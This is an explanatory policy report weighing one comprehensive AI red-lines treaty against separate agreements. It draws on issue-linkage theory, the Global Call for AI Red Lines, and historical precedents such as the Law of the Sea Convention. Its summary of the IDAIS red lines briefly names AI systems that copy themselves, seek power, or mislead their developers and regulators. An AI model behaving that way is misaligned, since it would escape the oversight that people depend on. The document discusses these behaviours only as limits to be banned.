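# One comprehensive AI red lines treaty or separate agreements reached piece by piece

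## The choice between one AI red lines treaty and separate agreements

An AI red line is a limit, with no exceptions, on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. One example would be a rule that no AI system may ever launch a nuclear weapon. Some companies and individual countries have set such limits for themselves, but a limit in one country gives little protection against dangers that start in another, so many governments and scientists want international red lines. Governments can negotiate many limits together and write them into one binding agreement, a comprehensive treaty. Or they can take the piecemeal approach and adopt each limit separately, whenever and wherever enough states will accept it.

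The choice between one treaty and separate agreements matters when one limit is easier to agree on than the rest. Suppose the major powers would agree this year to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but to nothing else. A government that cares mostly about a harder limit, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves, must decide whether to accept the easier agreement now or save it for a larger bargain. That decision depends on how it expects the easier agreement to affect the chances of the harder one.

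### Six candidate red lines and where states discuss them

As of early December 2026, states discuss the main candidates in very different places, and some of them hardly anywhere.

- *AI control of nuclear launch.* The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres put the same principle to the Security Council in November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).
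- *Autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without human control. States discuss these in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where in November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.
- *Help with weapons of mass destruction.* The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions already ban the weapons themselves. The organisation that oversees the chemical treaty began listing possible misuses of AI in a report of March 2026, which is expert groundwork and some way short of a negotiation.
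- *AI cyberattacks on infrastructure.* Risks in cyberspace come up in speeches, including Guterres's to the Security Council, but no forum of governments appears to be negotiating a limit.
- *Autonomous replication*, meaning AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Britain wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control, and the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), gives self-improving systems as the main reason.
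- *Development of superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability across the board. No forum of governments appears to be discussing a ban on building it. The British proposal comes nearest, since self-improvement is one possible route there.

Nobody planned this spread. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described how it came about in an interview with the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg. A UN human rights investigator raised autonomous weapons in 2013, and the issue moved to the Geneva arms control body the following year. The Human Rights Council passed resolutions on AI from 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, produced its ethical framework in 2021. By 2025, the weapons discussion had expanded from Geneva to New York, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Governments therefore already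 take the piecemeal approach by default. Negotiating a comprehensive treaty would mean either taking issues away from bodies that have worked on them for years or leaving those issues out.

The candidate red lines also differ in kind. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates limits on uses from limits on behaviours. A limit on a use binds the people who deploy a system, even if the system is able to do the forbidden thing. A limit on a behaviour binds the developer, who must show before release that the system will not do it, even when a user tells it to. Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons are uses, mostly by armed forces, while replication is a behaviour. A ban on superintelligence fits neither description well, because it would prohibit building the system at all. One treaty covering all of these would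 need generals, weapons inspectors and AI engineers in the same negotiation.

Some red lines are also much closer to being ready for a treaty than others. The OECD post treats self-replication as fairly easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder, because it is unclear whether the term covers a system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task. The post also says that developers probably cannot prove that current language models will stay inside a behavioural red line. These differences support adopting limits one by one as they become definable, though less strongly if the first limits are ready because they require nobody to give anything up.

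### What states can sign

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law, but only on the states that join it. A political commitment is a public undertaking by governments that has no legal force. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, for instance, 27 countries and the European Union signed a commitment to identify thresholds of risk that the most advanced AI must not cross without effective safeguards. A government that signed and then did nothing would face embarrassment at most. Political commitments are quicker to make, though, because no parliament has to ratify them. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is another example.

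A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty but excludes a provision, or changes its effect, for itself. Whether reservations are allowed matters a great deal to the choice between one treaty and separate agreements. If a six-part treaty permits them, a state can join and opt out of the two parts it dislikes, so the treaty becomes a set of separate agreements in one document. A treaty that forbids reservations is a package deal, which each state must accept or reject as a whole.

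The Geneva weapons talks operate by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a text. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that the likely result is a lowest common denominator. Under such a rule, a longer treaty gives each state more to object to, though it may also include something that state wants.

That second possibility is the reason for issue linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. There are already issues that could be linked. Dwan recalls that some developing countries suspected AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them, much as they see the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants urged an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of AI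 chips, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Nobody there made one proposal conditional on the other, but a comprehensive treaty could.

A framework convention is a middle option between a single treaty and separate agreements. States first adopt a treaty with general duties and institutions, and leave the specific limits to protocols, which are further treaties under the first one that states usually join separately. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has this form, with protocols on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, among others. Governments can start before they agree on the hard parts, but a state can join the framework and take part in its meetings while staying out of the one protocol that would restrain it. In terms of what each state has to accept, a framework convention is therefore closer to separate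 agreements than its single name suggests.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, published its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in March 2024, before anyone had campaigned for a deadline. The statement lists five red lines. AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and participation. They should not act to unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They should also not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other four lines.

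For enforcement, the scientists wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. This second proposal is a form of issue linkage, since it offers trade in exchange for safety rules. It assumes that enough large markets would agree to jointly deny access to countries that fall short, which would itself be hard to negotiate.

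The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the campaign. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By the summer of 2026 the campaign listed over 300 people and 90 organisations. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, as Transformer noted in *Nobel laureates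 and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

The Call did not specify the red lines. The campaign offers ten examples, from nuclear command to child safety, but endorses none in particular because it thinks scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. This probably helped it gather signatures, and it also let people with quite different lists support the same text. For example, the digital rights group GPD (2026) saw broad agreement on red lines for biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems, none of which is on the 2024 scientists' list.

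The organisers were also vague about what would count as success. The Call asks for a working, enforced agreement by the end of 2026. Their answers to common questions describe a much smaller target for the same date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. Getting from the decision to negotiate to an agreement in force usually takes years. They add that any treaty should contain a clear list of prohibitions, means of verification and an independent body to oversee it, which leans towards the comprehensive approach without committing to it.

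With four weeks to go, the agreement the signatories asked for does not exist. More than 170 countries sent representatives to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). In September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France then gathered governments and seven companies behind its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of interrupting their models, but the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews in *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, which had helped lead the Global Call, said the text lacks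 means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Even the smaller target looks out of reach. Guterres asked in November for a multilateral framework within a year, and on 1 December Hungary's technology minister was still asking the EU to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News in *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Britain wants its compact signed at a summit in November 2027. Of the compact's four proposed guardrails, only the requirement that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in resembles a red line. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

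### The trust-building claim and the pressure-relief claim

Are these small agreements steps towards a binding limit, or substitutes for one? Two opposed claims run through the debate.

The trust-building claim is that an early, narrow agreement makes a later, harder one more likely. Officials who have negotiated one text know each other, have a working channel, and have seen the other side keep a promise. The claim applies most naturally to confidence-building measures, because governments give up little by accepting them. These measures, such as a hotline or advance notification, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. In recommendations published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, experts from China and Europe hope that regular exchanges will gradually build consensus "as a foundation for further cooperation". The OECD post describes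 red lines themselves as groundwork for shared standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. These hopes about how diplomacy works can be tested against history.

According to the pressure-relief claim, the same early agreement makes the harder one less likely by weakening demand for it. Governments accept limits partly because voters, scientists and other governments push them to. Once the early agreement is signed, those groups have a reason to stop pushing, and a reluctant government can cite it as evidence that it has acted. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made a similar complaint after the weapons talks, saying that states had agreed "it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

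The order of two agreements is weak evidence that the first led to the second. If two rivals open a hotline and limit their weapons some years later, the hotline may have helped. But better relations overall may have produced both, or the limit might have come sooner without the hotline. To credit trust-building, a historian would want evidence that the first agreement contributed to the second. For example, negotiators might have used a channel or inspection system created by the first agreement, or officials might have cited the other side's compliance as a reason for going further. It would be even stronger evidence if a government had refused the harder limit before the first agreement and accepted it afterwards for reasons connected with that agreement.

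If a narrow agreement instead relieves pressure for further action, we would expect public concern, campaign membership and parliamentary attention to fall after the signing even though the danger had not. We would also expect governments to cite the agreement when they decline to do more, and the activity it doesn't cover to continue or grow. The strongest evidence would be a more demanding agreement that was achievable before governments signed the narrow one but not afterwards. The absence of a more demanding agreement would not by itself show that the narrow one relieved pressure, since one may never have been achievable, in which case the narrow agreement was a gain.

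Both effects can also occur in the same case, since an early agreement may build trust among officials while reducing pressure from everyone else. Which effect matters more depends on what was blocking the harder agreement. If governments want a limit but fear that the other side will cheat, an early agreement should help by building trust. If a government does not want the limit and only pressure could move it, an early agreement may well do harm. The second case better fits Washington's public position in late 2026. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press noted in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

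## How linking issues makes an agreement possible or blocks it

A government that does not want a limit on AI may still accept one if it gets something else in return. Imagine that state A wants a ban on AI systems that copy themselves, and state B does not. B wants A to share advanced AI chips, which A would rather keep. The table uses invented numbers to show how much better or worse off each state would be if they agreed on each issue, with zero meaning no agreement.

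| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: ban on self-copying systems | +5 | −2 |
| Issue 2: A shares its chips | −3 | +4 |
| Issues 1 and 2 together | +2 | +2 |
| Issue 3: limit on autonomous weapons | −4 | +1 |
| All three together | −2 | +3 |

Issues 1 and 2 each fail alone, because B loses 2 from the ban and A loses 3 from sharing chips. Both states sign when the issues are combined, because A gains 5 from the ban and B gains 4 from the chips, which leaves each state 2 better off. Each still dislikes the part it loses from, but accepts it to get the other part.

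Now B asks for a limit on autonomous weapons, which A's armed forces rely on. With all three issues in the package, A ends up at −2 and refuses. B could rescue the deal with a side payment, meaning money or a favour on some other matter, worth between 2 and 3. A smaller payment would leave A worse off than with no deal, and a larger one would leave B worse off. If they settle on 2.5, each state gains only half a point, whereas each would gain 2 if they dropped the weapons limit. The limit hurts A more than it helps B, so both are better off without it. A negotiator who insists that one treaty must cover everything would keep the limit in and could lose the whole agreement.

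### Why the order of agreements matters

If A shares its chips first and trusts B to accept the ban later, B gains 4 and A loses 3. Accepting the ban would then reduce B's gain to 2, so B has no reason to accept it, and A would get nothing in return for its chips. A can foresee this and will probably refuse to go first. Likewise, if B accepts the ban first, A gains 5 and has no reason to share its chips. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

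For the trade to work in stages, B must have a reason to follow through. The first agreement could say that chip sharing starts only when the ban takes effect. A could also send the chips in yearly batches and stop if B breaks its promise. Or B might keep its word because it wants more deals with A later, as models of trust describe. Without such a reason, separate agreements can only include limits that already benefit every state whose participation is necessary.

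Both sides seem to want to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Suppose a rule to that effect is worth +1 to A and +3 to B, while the ban on self-copying systems is worth −2 to B. They could sign the launch rule at once. But A could also refuse to sign it unless B accepts the ban too. B would then be choosing between +1 (3 minus 2) and nothing, and should take the package. If A signs the launch rule first, B keeps its 3 and will reject the ban.

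This is a bargaining version of the pressure-relief claim, and it doesn't depend on campaigners losing interest. It works only if B believes that A would really go without the launch rule. B might well doubt that, because A would lose a point itself and leave a nuclear danger in place. If the launch rule were worth only +1 to B, the package would leave B at −1, and A would gain nothing by waiting. So signing early gives away leverage only if the other side would gain more from the easy agreement than it would lose from the hard one, and would have believed a threat to withhold the easy one.

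### Leverage, mutual gain and shared knowledge

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, the economists Tollison and Willett (1979) gave two reasons why states link issues. In most of the well-known cases, they wrote, a country with bargaining or veto power on one issue was trying to extend that power to others. The second reason, which they took from the economic theory of exchange, is that linking issues can benefit both sides and let them complete more agreements than they could by negotiating one issue at a time.

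Trading chips for the ban links the two issues in a way that benefits both sides. Holding back the launch rule is leverage, because B would prefer that rule on its own. The difference probably still matters after signing, since a state that A has pushed into a package has more reason to look for a way out.

In 1980, the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical linkage from substantive linkage. In tactical linkage, negotiators tie together unrelated issues to get a better bargain. The Nixon administration did this when it got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. In substantive linkage, negotiators join issues because they have come to understand that the problems are connected. Haas thought that what counts as one "issue" changes as knowledge and objectives change.

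Some AI red lines are substantively linked. A system that copies itself onto other people's computers would usually have to break into them first, so a rule on replication and a rule on cyberattacks deal with much the same behaviour. Chips and replication are less closely connected, so a deal that joined them would be mostly tactical. Substantive links ought to last longer, because the reason for keeping the issues together remains after each party has received what it bargained for.

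Haas also thought that negotiators could package issues too early. His example was the Law of the Sea talks, which traded navigation rights against seabed rules, among many other issues. He thought ocean resources had little in common except being in or under the sea. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, rejects his view outright. Either way, the worry applies to AI, because the candidate red lines also call for very different kinds of expertise.

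Linkage can also help negotiators learn what the other side wants. In talks about a single limit, every government has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) argues that when talks cover two or more issues, a state can credibly signal which of them matters more to it. Heather McKibben, in a 2008 dissertation, modelled two players bargaining over two issues and found that they reveal their interests more truthfully the more the gains and losses on the two issues offset each other. This supports pairing issues with opposite winners, but gives less support to a long list of red lines if the same state loses on nearly all of them.

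### What a larger package costs

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when negotiators add or remove issues and parties. A new issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that everyone prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, as the autonomous weapons limit did above. Sebenius added that unexpected complexity, negotiating costs and the need for more information can change the result. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that Tollison and Willett, who first made the case for linkage, also stressed these higher costs.

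When red lines are combined in one treaty, an objection to one can block them all. Suppose there are six red lines, and each has a 10% chance of containing something that a state whose consent is essential will not accept, whatever it is offered in return. If states negotiate the six separately, they will agree on between five and six on average. If they combine them in an all-or-nothing treaty, it has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of passing, and if it fails they get none. If the chance of a fatal objection to each red line is 30%, separate negotiations still produce about four on average, but the treaty's chance falls to 12%. This calculation assumes that the objections are independent, and it leaves out the trades that only a package allows. It is therefore strongest as an argument against packaging limits that could have passed separately.

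A state can also hold out for a reward. Suppose the deal on chips and self-copying systems needs the consent of three more states, and each of them would lose 1 from it. A and B have gained 4 between them, which is enough to make up the total loss of 3. But each of the three can block the whole package, so each may ask for more than it loses. If they all demand 2, the total of 6 exceeds what A and B have gained, and the deal collapses, although it could have left everyone better off.

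Leaving the three states out avoids the problem if A and B can carry out the deal alone. Whether they can do so with AI depends on which limit they are negotiating. Two governments can promise each other to keep AI out of their own launch systems, but a ban on self-copying systems protects nobody if a developer in a third country builds one.

### Keeping the bargain after signing

Linking issues can also help sustain an agreement, because a state that cheats on one issue may lose its benefits from another. *Linkage Politics* models this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if the other then stops cooperating. In the model, a player can punish cheating on one issue by ending cooperation on a different one.

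*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes the benefit of linkage as a better use of "slack enforcement power", meaning that deterrence beyond what one agreement needs can help enforce another. In another invented example, B could gain 4 by cheating on a first agreement but would lose future benefits worth 10 if that agreement collapsed. B could gain 8 by cheating on a second agreement but would lose only 5 if that one collapsed. If the agreements are separate, B keeps the first and breaks the second. If a breach of either ends both, B can gain at most 12 by cheating and would lose 15, so it keeps both.

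According to the same paper, linkage can weaken enforcement when the issues are complements, meaning that each agreement is worth more when the other is in place. B then loses most of the value as soon as either agreement fails, so threatening to end both adds little. Some red lines may be complements. For example, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is worth less if AI cyberattacks can corrupt the warnings those humans see.

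If a breach of one agreement ends both, a dispute over the less stable agreement can also end the one that was working well. Even a false accusation might be enough.

### Linkage in farm trade talks

Farm trade is a good test of the theory because rich countries have protected their farmers long after opening most other markets. Davis (2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999 in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, and found that linking farm products to industrial goods made both more willing to open their farm markets. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an earlier version, sets out the method and the numbers.

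Davis treated the negotiation over each farm product as a separate case, which gave her 153 cases for Japan and 114 for the EU. She recorded whether each one ended in no liberalisation, a minor change or a major one. She also scored how firmly the talks tied agriculture to other sectors.

- A score of 0 meant that the talks covered agriculture only.
- Talks that covered several sectors but let each move at its own pace scored 1. These included negotiations in APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.
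- The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–1979) scored 2. It ended in ten agreements, and governments could pick the ones they liked.
- The Uruguay Round (1986–1994) scored 3, because governments had to accept or reject the results as a whole. Davis gave the same score to legal complaints that covered farm and industrial goods together.

In Davis's model, with the other factors held at their averages, raising the score from 0 to 3 increased the predicted chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the EU. The strongest American threats of retaliation increased it by 38 points for Japan, but Davis found no reliable effect of threats for the EU.

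She attributes the result to who lobbied. In 1991 the head of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, put every part of the Uruguay Round into a single draft. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Two years later, Japan ended its ban on importing rice. At the 1998 APEC talks, by contrast, governments could set their own pace in each sector. Japanese business stayed mostly quiet, and Japan refused to make even a small concession on fish.

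The Uruguay Round also shows how one dispute can hold up everything else. Latin American governments walked out of a 1990 meeting in Brussels, saying they would negotiate nothing until the United States, the EU and Japan agreed to serious farm reform. The meeting failed and the round ran for several more years. But the failure helped persuade EU ministers that they had to reform their farm policy. The walkout made the link between farm reform and the other issues believable, but only by putting the rest of the deal at risk.

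The direction of the effect Davis found seems more reliable than its estimated size of 70 points. The Uruguay Round supplied only about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones, and those cases were parts of one negotiation. Davis controlled for economic growth and budget pressure, but anything else special about those years could account for some of the effect. She also measured the format of the talks, which is only a stand-in for the offers governments made to each other.

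Davis also found that legal rulings could open the Japanese market without a package. When a GATT panel ruled that a Japanese farm policy broke trade law, the predicted chance of major liberalisation rose from about 28% to 93%, nearly as large an effect as strong linkage had. Most of these cases concerned a single product. A ruling made it easier for politicians to defend an unpopular change at home. Rulings didn't always work, however, and the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing two. For AI red lines, this suggests that a separate agreement can be powerful where clear rules and a respected judge already exist, but AI does not have either yet.

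### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Alliances concern security, so they are closer to AI limits than farm tariffs are. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, examined whether offering trade cooperation made agreement more likely in European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. He collected data on failed negotiations as well as successful ones. Signed treaties alone can't show whether a tactic works, because governments may have used it just as often in the talks that failed.

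Poast then used matching to compare negotiations that included a trade offer with otherwise similar ones that did not. He found that trade offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports an increase of 36 percentage points. He found no positive effect between 1815 and 1859, when governments valued such offers less, but that period had few cases. Adding an issue presumably helps only if the other side wants what is offered.

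Sceptics of linkage say that governments add issues to a deal mostly when they would have agreed anyway. Matching similar negotiations addresses this objection only as far as the historical records show how close the two sides already were. The records may also omit trade offers made in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. Still, Poast compared successes with failures directly, so his study is the better evidence that linkage helps states reach a security agreement.

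Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, also examined whether linked agreements last by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. These states have trouble keeping allies because they are fairly likely to be invaded. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often.

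### How far the results carry to limits on AI

Neither Davis nor Poast studied rivals who agreed to limit what they could build. Poast's governments were choosing partners, often against a shared enemy, and everyone can see whether a government keeps a promise to fight beside an ally. Davis measured what governments agreed to, not whether they complied, but American exporters would have noticed if Japan had quietly kept a rice quota. By contrast, a government that secretly lets a laboratory work on self-copying AI systems might go undetected for years.

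Poor detection weakens the threat to end both agreements. In the enforcement example, B could gain 12 by cheating and would lose 15 if caught. If B expects a 50% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so it still benefits from cheating. A would need to catch at least 80% of breaches for the threat to work. Adding more issues increases B's potential loss but doesn't help A detect breaches.

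A trade is especially risky when only one side can check that it is getting what it was promised. B can count the chips A sends, but A may have no good way to check that B is observing the ban. B could collect its gain of 4 and secretly break the ban to avoid the loss of 2. Any plan to use American export controls on chips as leverage faces this problem. Sending the chips in batches helps only if A learns of a breach before the last batch has gone.

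It is also unclear who would lobby for a deal as Japan's exporters did. Chip companies want to sell abroad and might lobby for a treaty that opened markets in return for safety limits. The AI developers bound by those limits could lobby against it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may also resist, and can often do so without a public fight.

Inspections would make cheating easier to catch, but governments would have to negotiate them too, and they could expose commercial or military secrets. In the first example, A and B together gain 4 from trading chips for the ban. If the exposed secrets were worth more than that, no side payment between A and B could make the deal worthwhile for both.

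## The Law of the Sea Convention: one package for every issue, 1973–1994

Governments have tried both approaches on the oceans. In 1958 they adopted four separate conventions, but could not agree how far out to sea a country's territory reaches. Between 1973 and 1982 they negotiated that question and nearly every other use of the sea as a package deal, and produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. About 170 states have joined it, but the United States, whose diplomats helped write it, has not.

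### The four conventions of 1958

The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts treaties, had prepared a single text of 73 articles covering the law of the sea. The 86 states that met in Geneva in 1958 divided it into four conventions. One covered the territorial sea, the belt of coastal water in which a state has nearly the same powers as on land. The others covered the high seas, fishing, and the continental shelf, which is the shallow seabed off a coast. The conference put the rules for taking disputes to court in an optional protocol. A state could join any of the four conventions without joining the others.

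The dates and counts in the table come from the International Law Commission's *Law of the sea*.

| Agreement | Entry into force | Parties in October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| High seas | September 1962 | 62 |
| Continental shelf | June 1964 | 57 |
| Territorial sea | September 1964 | 51 |
| Fishing | March 1966 | 37 |
| Optional protocol on disputes | September 1962 | 37 |
| 1982 Law of the Sea Convention | November 1994 | 143 |

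The fishing convention attracted the fewest states of the four. It let a coastal state impose conservation rules on foreign fleets if six months of talks had failed. According to a United Nations history (1998), governments on the whole never put these rules into practice. A country with a large fishing fleet had little to gain from them, and nothing in the other three conventions required it to accept them. Tullio Treves, a law of the sea judge, adds in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that most newly independent states did not join the 1958 conventions. The table somewhat overstates the 1982 treaty's relative appeal, because once it existed, states had less reason to join the older ones.

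None of the four conventions fixed the width of the territorial sea. An American proposal in 1958 fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *Law of the Sea Geneva Conference*). A delegate afterwards told a UN committee that the gap "could well weaken those conventions", the UN meeting record shows. By the end of the year, the General Assembly had called a second conference. Evidently, countries still wanted a rule on the width despite the partial agreement of 1958.

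At the second conference, in 1960, the United States and Canada proposed a territorial sea of six nautical miles and a fishing zone of six more. *Many a Slip* (Sellars, 2020) describes how they sought the votes they lacked by drafting an amendment that gave coastal states some preferential fishing rights on the high seas. The head of the American delegation also privately offered to drop US claims to fish in the waters of several Latin American countries if their governments supported the plan or abstained.

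These offers did not win enough votes. India wanted foreign warships to ask permission before entering coastal waters, but the Western governments would promise only to give notice. Japan, which had a large long-distance fishing fleet, moved from support to abstention because of the amendment on fishing rights. Hours before the vote, Chile and Ecuador told their delegates to vote against the plan. It received 54 votes to 28, with five abstentions. If Ecuador had abstained, as the Americans had expected, the vote would have been 54 to 27, exactly the two-thirds needed.

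The sponsors were already linking issues in 1960, but they had few issues to trade. Their concession on fishing pleased coastal states but lost Japan's support, and they offered India nothing in exchange for dropping its demand on warships. This supports the case for a wider package. Still, a defeat by one vote is weak evidence that separate talks could never have settled the width of the territorial sea. A six-mile rule might not have lasted, because 66 countries were claiming twelve miles by the time the third conference began.

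### How the third conference held the package together

The third conference could have had a much shorter agenda. In early 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a conference limited to straits, flights over them, the width of the territorial sea, and fisheries. That November, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, called for international control of the deep seabed, where lumps of metal-bearing rock seemed likely to be very valuable. The number of independent states had roughly doubled in the preceding decade, and many of the new ones cared at least as much about fish and minerals as about navigation.

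The General Assembly combined the two agendas in 1970 because, it said, ocean problems "are closely interrelated and need to be considered as a whole". Ernst Haas disputed this view, arguing that negotiators had packaged ocean issues too early. The 1973 mandate was for a single convention on "all matters relating to the law of the sea" (quoted in Lewis, *The ‘Constitution for the Oceans’?*, 2025).

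About 160 states took part in the negotiations. Developing countries could outvote the naval powers, but a treaty on navigation would achieve little if those powers ignored it. An American delegate said in a press report carried by i-law that "the countries with the votes do not have the power," and that the countries with the power did not have the votes. Sellars writes that the defeat of 1960 had shaken Western governments' confidence in treaty-making by vote. They therefore pressed for agreement by consensus on a single package covering every issue.

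Under a "Gentleman's Agreement", the conference would not vote on matters of substance until it had exhausted every effort at consensus. Deciding that it had done so required the agreement of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states taking part in the session (United Nations, 2014). Unlike in the Geneva weapons talks, which had a consensus rule, a single objector could slow the conference down but could not stop it, and every delegation knew that a vote might come at the end.

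The conference also began without a draft. In 1975 it asked the chairmen of its three main committees to write one text each, and left them free to choose among the existing proposals or use their own wording. Two years later the conference's officers merged these texts into one, and the conference agreed that they would change it only where a proposal had widespread and substantial support. From then on, a government that wanted to change an article had to persuade many others first. Much of the bargaining took place in small groups, which had to bring their results back to the full conference.

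The final text banned reservations except where an article expressly permitted them. Without this ban, a coastal state could have taken the new fishing rights and opted out of letting foreign navies through its straits. In *Keynote Address*, the Singapore-based law scholar Robert Beckman (2016) considers consensus and the all-or-nothing package the two critical reasons the conference succeeded.

### Who gave what

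Straits were among the hardest issues. When the conference opened, 25 states still claimed the traditional three miles of territorial sea, fifteen claimed between three and twelve, 66 claimed twelve, and eight claimed 200. The naval powers resisted a twelve-mile limit because it would have put more than 100 international straits under national sovereignty, including the Strait of Gibraltar, which is only eight miles wide.

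Foreign ships may cross a territorial sea if they do not threaten the coastal state, a right called innocent passage. But submarines must surface and show their flag, and foreign aircraft have no right to fly overhead. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore wanted straits to have the same status as the high seas. The countries along the straits refused because foreign warships so close to shore might threaten them or draw them into other countries' conflicts.

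The compromise was a new right called transit passage. Ships and aircraft may go through a strait without hindrance if they keep moving, follow safety and pollution rules, and do not threaten the coastal state. For every other purpose, the strait is part of the coastal state's territorial sea. The naval powers could accept the twelve-mile limit because this right secured their routes.

| Issue | Maritime and industrial states gave up | Coastal and developing states gave up |
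|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | The three-mile limit | Claims beyond twelve miles |
| Straits | High-seas status for straits | The power to hold foreign ships to innocent passage |
| Exclusive economic zone | Open access to fish within 200 miles of other countries' coasts | Full sovereignty out to 200 miles, which a few had claimed |
| Deep seabed mining | The freedom to mine under their own rules | Very little, until 1994 |

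In the exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 miles from shore, the coastal state controls the fish, oil and minerals, while everyone else may still sail, fly and lay cables. Chile, Peru and Ecuador had claimed 200 miles since around 1950, mainly to keep foreign fishing fleets out. The United Nations history estimates that these zones cover some 38 million square nautical miles. They put about 87% of the known and estimated undersea oil and gas within some country's jurisdiction.

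The zone benefited countries with coasts, whether rich or poor. According to the United Nations account of 2014, both the group of coastal states and the rival group of landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states included developed and developing countries. This probably made trades easier, because the same governments did not lose on every issue.

Industrial states made most of the concessions on seabed mining. In 1970 the General Assembly had declared the minerals beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind". Part XI of the convention set up an International Seabed Authority to supervise mining there, so developing countries stood to share in an industry that few of them could have built. The 1982 text even required mining companies to make their technology available, on commercial terms, to the Authority's own mining enterprise.

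### The 1982 vote and the 1994 rewriting

By 1981 the draft had consensus support on most of its provisions. But the Reagan administration, which took office that January, changed the American position on seabed mining. Treves writes that the remaining differences were irreconcilable only on Part XI. In April 1982 the conference decided that it had exhausted its efforts at consensus. It rejected a handful of amendments and, on 30 April, adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, voted against. The convention opened for signature on 10 December, and 117 states signed it that day.

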